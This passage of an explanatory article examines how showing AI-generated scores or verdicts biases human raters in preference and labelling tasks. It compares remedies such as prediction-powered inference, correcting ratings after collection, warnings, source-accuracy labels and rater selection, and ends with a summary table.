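The method has two main requirements:

- The people must rate a random sample. Ratings from routed items would give a misleading correction, because the AI's errors on those items are probably larger than usual.
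- The AI must not have learned from the same human ratings that correct it, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. For developers who have only one small set of ratings, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a version that uses it for both training and correction.

The raters must also not see the AI's scores. If seeing them moves the raters' own scores 35% of the way toward the AI's, as in the joke experiment, the measured error in the example shrinks from 0.6 to 0.39, and the estimate becomes 5.21 instead of 5.0. The margin of error also looks smaller, because the raters and the AI agree more closely.

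This method corrects averages, not individual ratings, which is a drawback for training. Developers can use it to estimate which of two models people prefer or how often a model's responses are harmful, but a reward model learns from a label on each pair of responses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method also works for some kinds of model fitting, including logistic regression. Their proof covers convex problems, which are mathematically simple and have a single best solution, but training a neural-network reward model is not a convex problem.

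### Removing the shift after collection

If a developer has already collected ratings with a display on the screen, they can try to undo its effect. If a displayed score $m$ exerts a constant pull $w$, the unaided rating is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{r - w\,m}{1 - w}$$

where $r$ is the rating the person gave. Take two raters who each gave a response 4 stars, one after seeing a predicted score of 5 and the other after seeing a 3. If the pull was 0.35, their unaided ratings would have been about 3.5 and 4.5. Without a record of what each rater saw, the two ratings look identical and no correction is possible.

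The formula works better for averages than for individuals, because some people may follow displayed scores more than others. If the first rater had ignored the displayed 5, the correction would wrongly lower their 4 to 3.5. Dividing by $1 - w$ also magnifies random error, by about half when $w$ is 0.35.

For choices between two responses, the developer can add a term for the display to the Bradley-Terry formula:

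$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + b\,h)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the screen showed a verdict favouring A, −1 if it showed one favouring B and 0 if it showed none, and $b$ is the strength of the hint. Training would then estimate the hint's effect separately from the quality of the responses. This works only if some pairs had no hint or a random one. If every rater saw the same hint for A, a learned gap of +0.4 could mean that A is better, or that B is better and the hint outweighed B's advantage. This extension follows from the formula but assumes that hints affect all raters and pairs equally.

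Zhou and colleagues' work on recommender systems also suggests that ratings alone are not enough. Adomavicius's group had more success changing the display to graphical designs, which reduced the bias.

A useful record would include the exact output shown, when it appeared, whether the rater opened it, and their ratings before and after they saw it. Eckman and colleagues recommend that labelling projects also keep what survey researchers call paradata, such as mouse movements and the time spent on each screen, though they note that collecting this data raises privacy concerns. A public preference dataset that contains only the final choices can't be corrected in this way, even if its creators documented the general procedure well.

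### Warnings, source labels and choosing raters

The easiest remedy is to tell raters to be careful. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested this on six analysts who labelled the topics in school improvement plans. The analysts' labels agreed with the AI's 54.6% of the time when they worked unaided and 73.4% when they saw its suggestions. When the suggestions came with instructions to be sceptical and an explanation of anchoring, agreement was 71.4%, so the warning removed only about a tenth of the increase.

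The study had only six people, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The analysts also reached the documents with warnings last, and two of them had already read the warning in an earlier stage. Akter and colleagues found no significant differences in how often each topic appeared, and inferred that the analysts had not relied on the AI too much. But suggestions can change which paragraphs receive a label without changing how many do.

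Other results for warnings are mixed. One warning may have reduced the influence of predicted ratings for a sitcom, but the warnings on Jain and colleagues' displays didn't stop raters from following wrong verdicts. Explanations may not help either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the AI added a visual explanation.

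Telling raters how good the source is should help more than a general warning, since it gives them a reason to adjust. In the meta-analysis of advice, people moved 48% of the way toward advice from sources described as high quality, 37% toward advice from neutral ones and still 32% toward advice from those described as low quality. Labelling a suggestion as AI-generated gives raters no information about its accuracy, and it made little difference to the ratings of the New York vaccine conversations.

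A developer can also train raters or select them. Eckman and colleagues report that when web surveys told people they were answering too fast, they slowed down, and the warnings did not cause them to quit. They also note that some labelling projects mix in items with known answers to catch raters who misunderstand the task. When raters are shown suggestions, a developer could attach wrong ones to some of these items to see who accepts suggestions without checking.

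The evidence for selecting raters by personality is weaker. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the "think first" screens mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. The results for choosing the best replacement fit that conclusion, but when the AI was wrong, the screens improved scores for spotting the right ingredient by 21 points for those people and 17 for the rest. Tests of how easily a person is anchored are too unreliable to use for hiring.

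The table includes two remedies from earlier sections for comparison.

| Remedy | Displayed output it suits | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating first | Labels, scores, critiques and verdicts, but not drafts | Four experiments, mostly showing less influence from wrong answers; little overall gain if the AI is usually right | An extra step; raters may ignore good corrections |
| Display on request or after a delay | Long critiques | One experiment, which mainly reported it together with rating first | Waiting time, or a record of clicks |
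| Hiding the output at random | Anything raters can work without | Statistical theory; measures the shift but doesn't reduce it on other items | Slower work on the hidden share |
| Prediction-powered inference | Scores and verdicts, which raters never see | Proofs, and tests on translation data | Corrects averages, not individual labels |
| Correction afterwards | Scores and simple verdicts | Mostly theoretical; the pull may vary between people | Full records, some unaided ratings and more noise |
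| Graphical display | Predicted scores | Experiments with recommendations; some bias remains | Very little |
| Warnings | Any | Weak and mixed | Almost nothing, but raters may also trust right answers less |
| Stating the source's accuracy | Labels, scores and verdicts | A large meta-analysis of advice; even poor advice has a strong pull | Reliable accuracy figures |
| Training and selecting raters | Outputs with errors that raters can check | Mostly indirect | Test items and time |
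| Evidence without a verdict | Factual claims | Helped new raters, but not experienced ones | Slower ratings |
| Warm-up items | Surrounding responses | One experiment with product reviews | A few discarded ratings per session |
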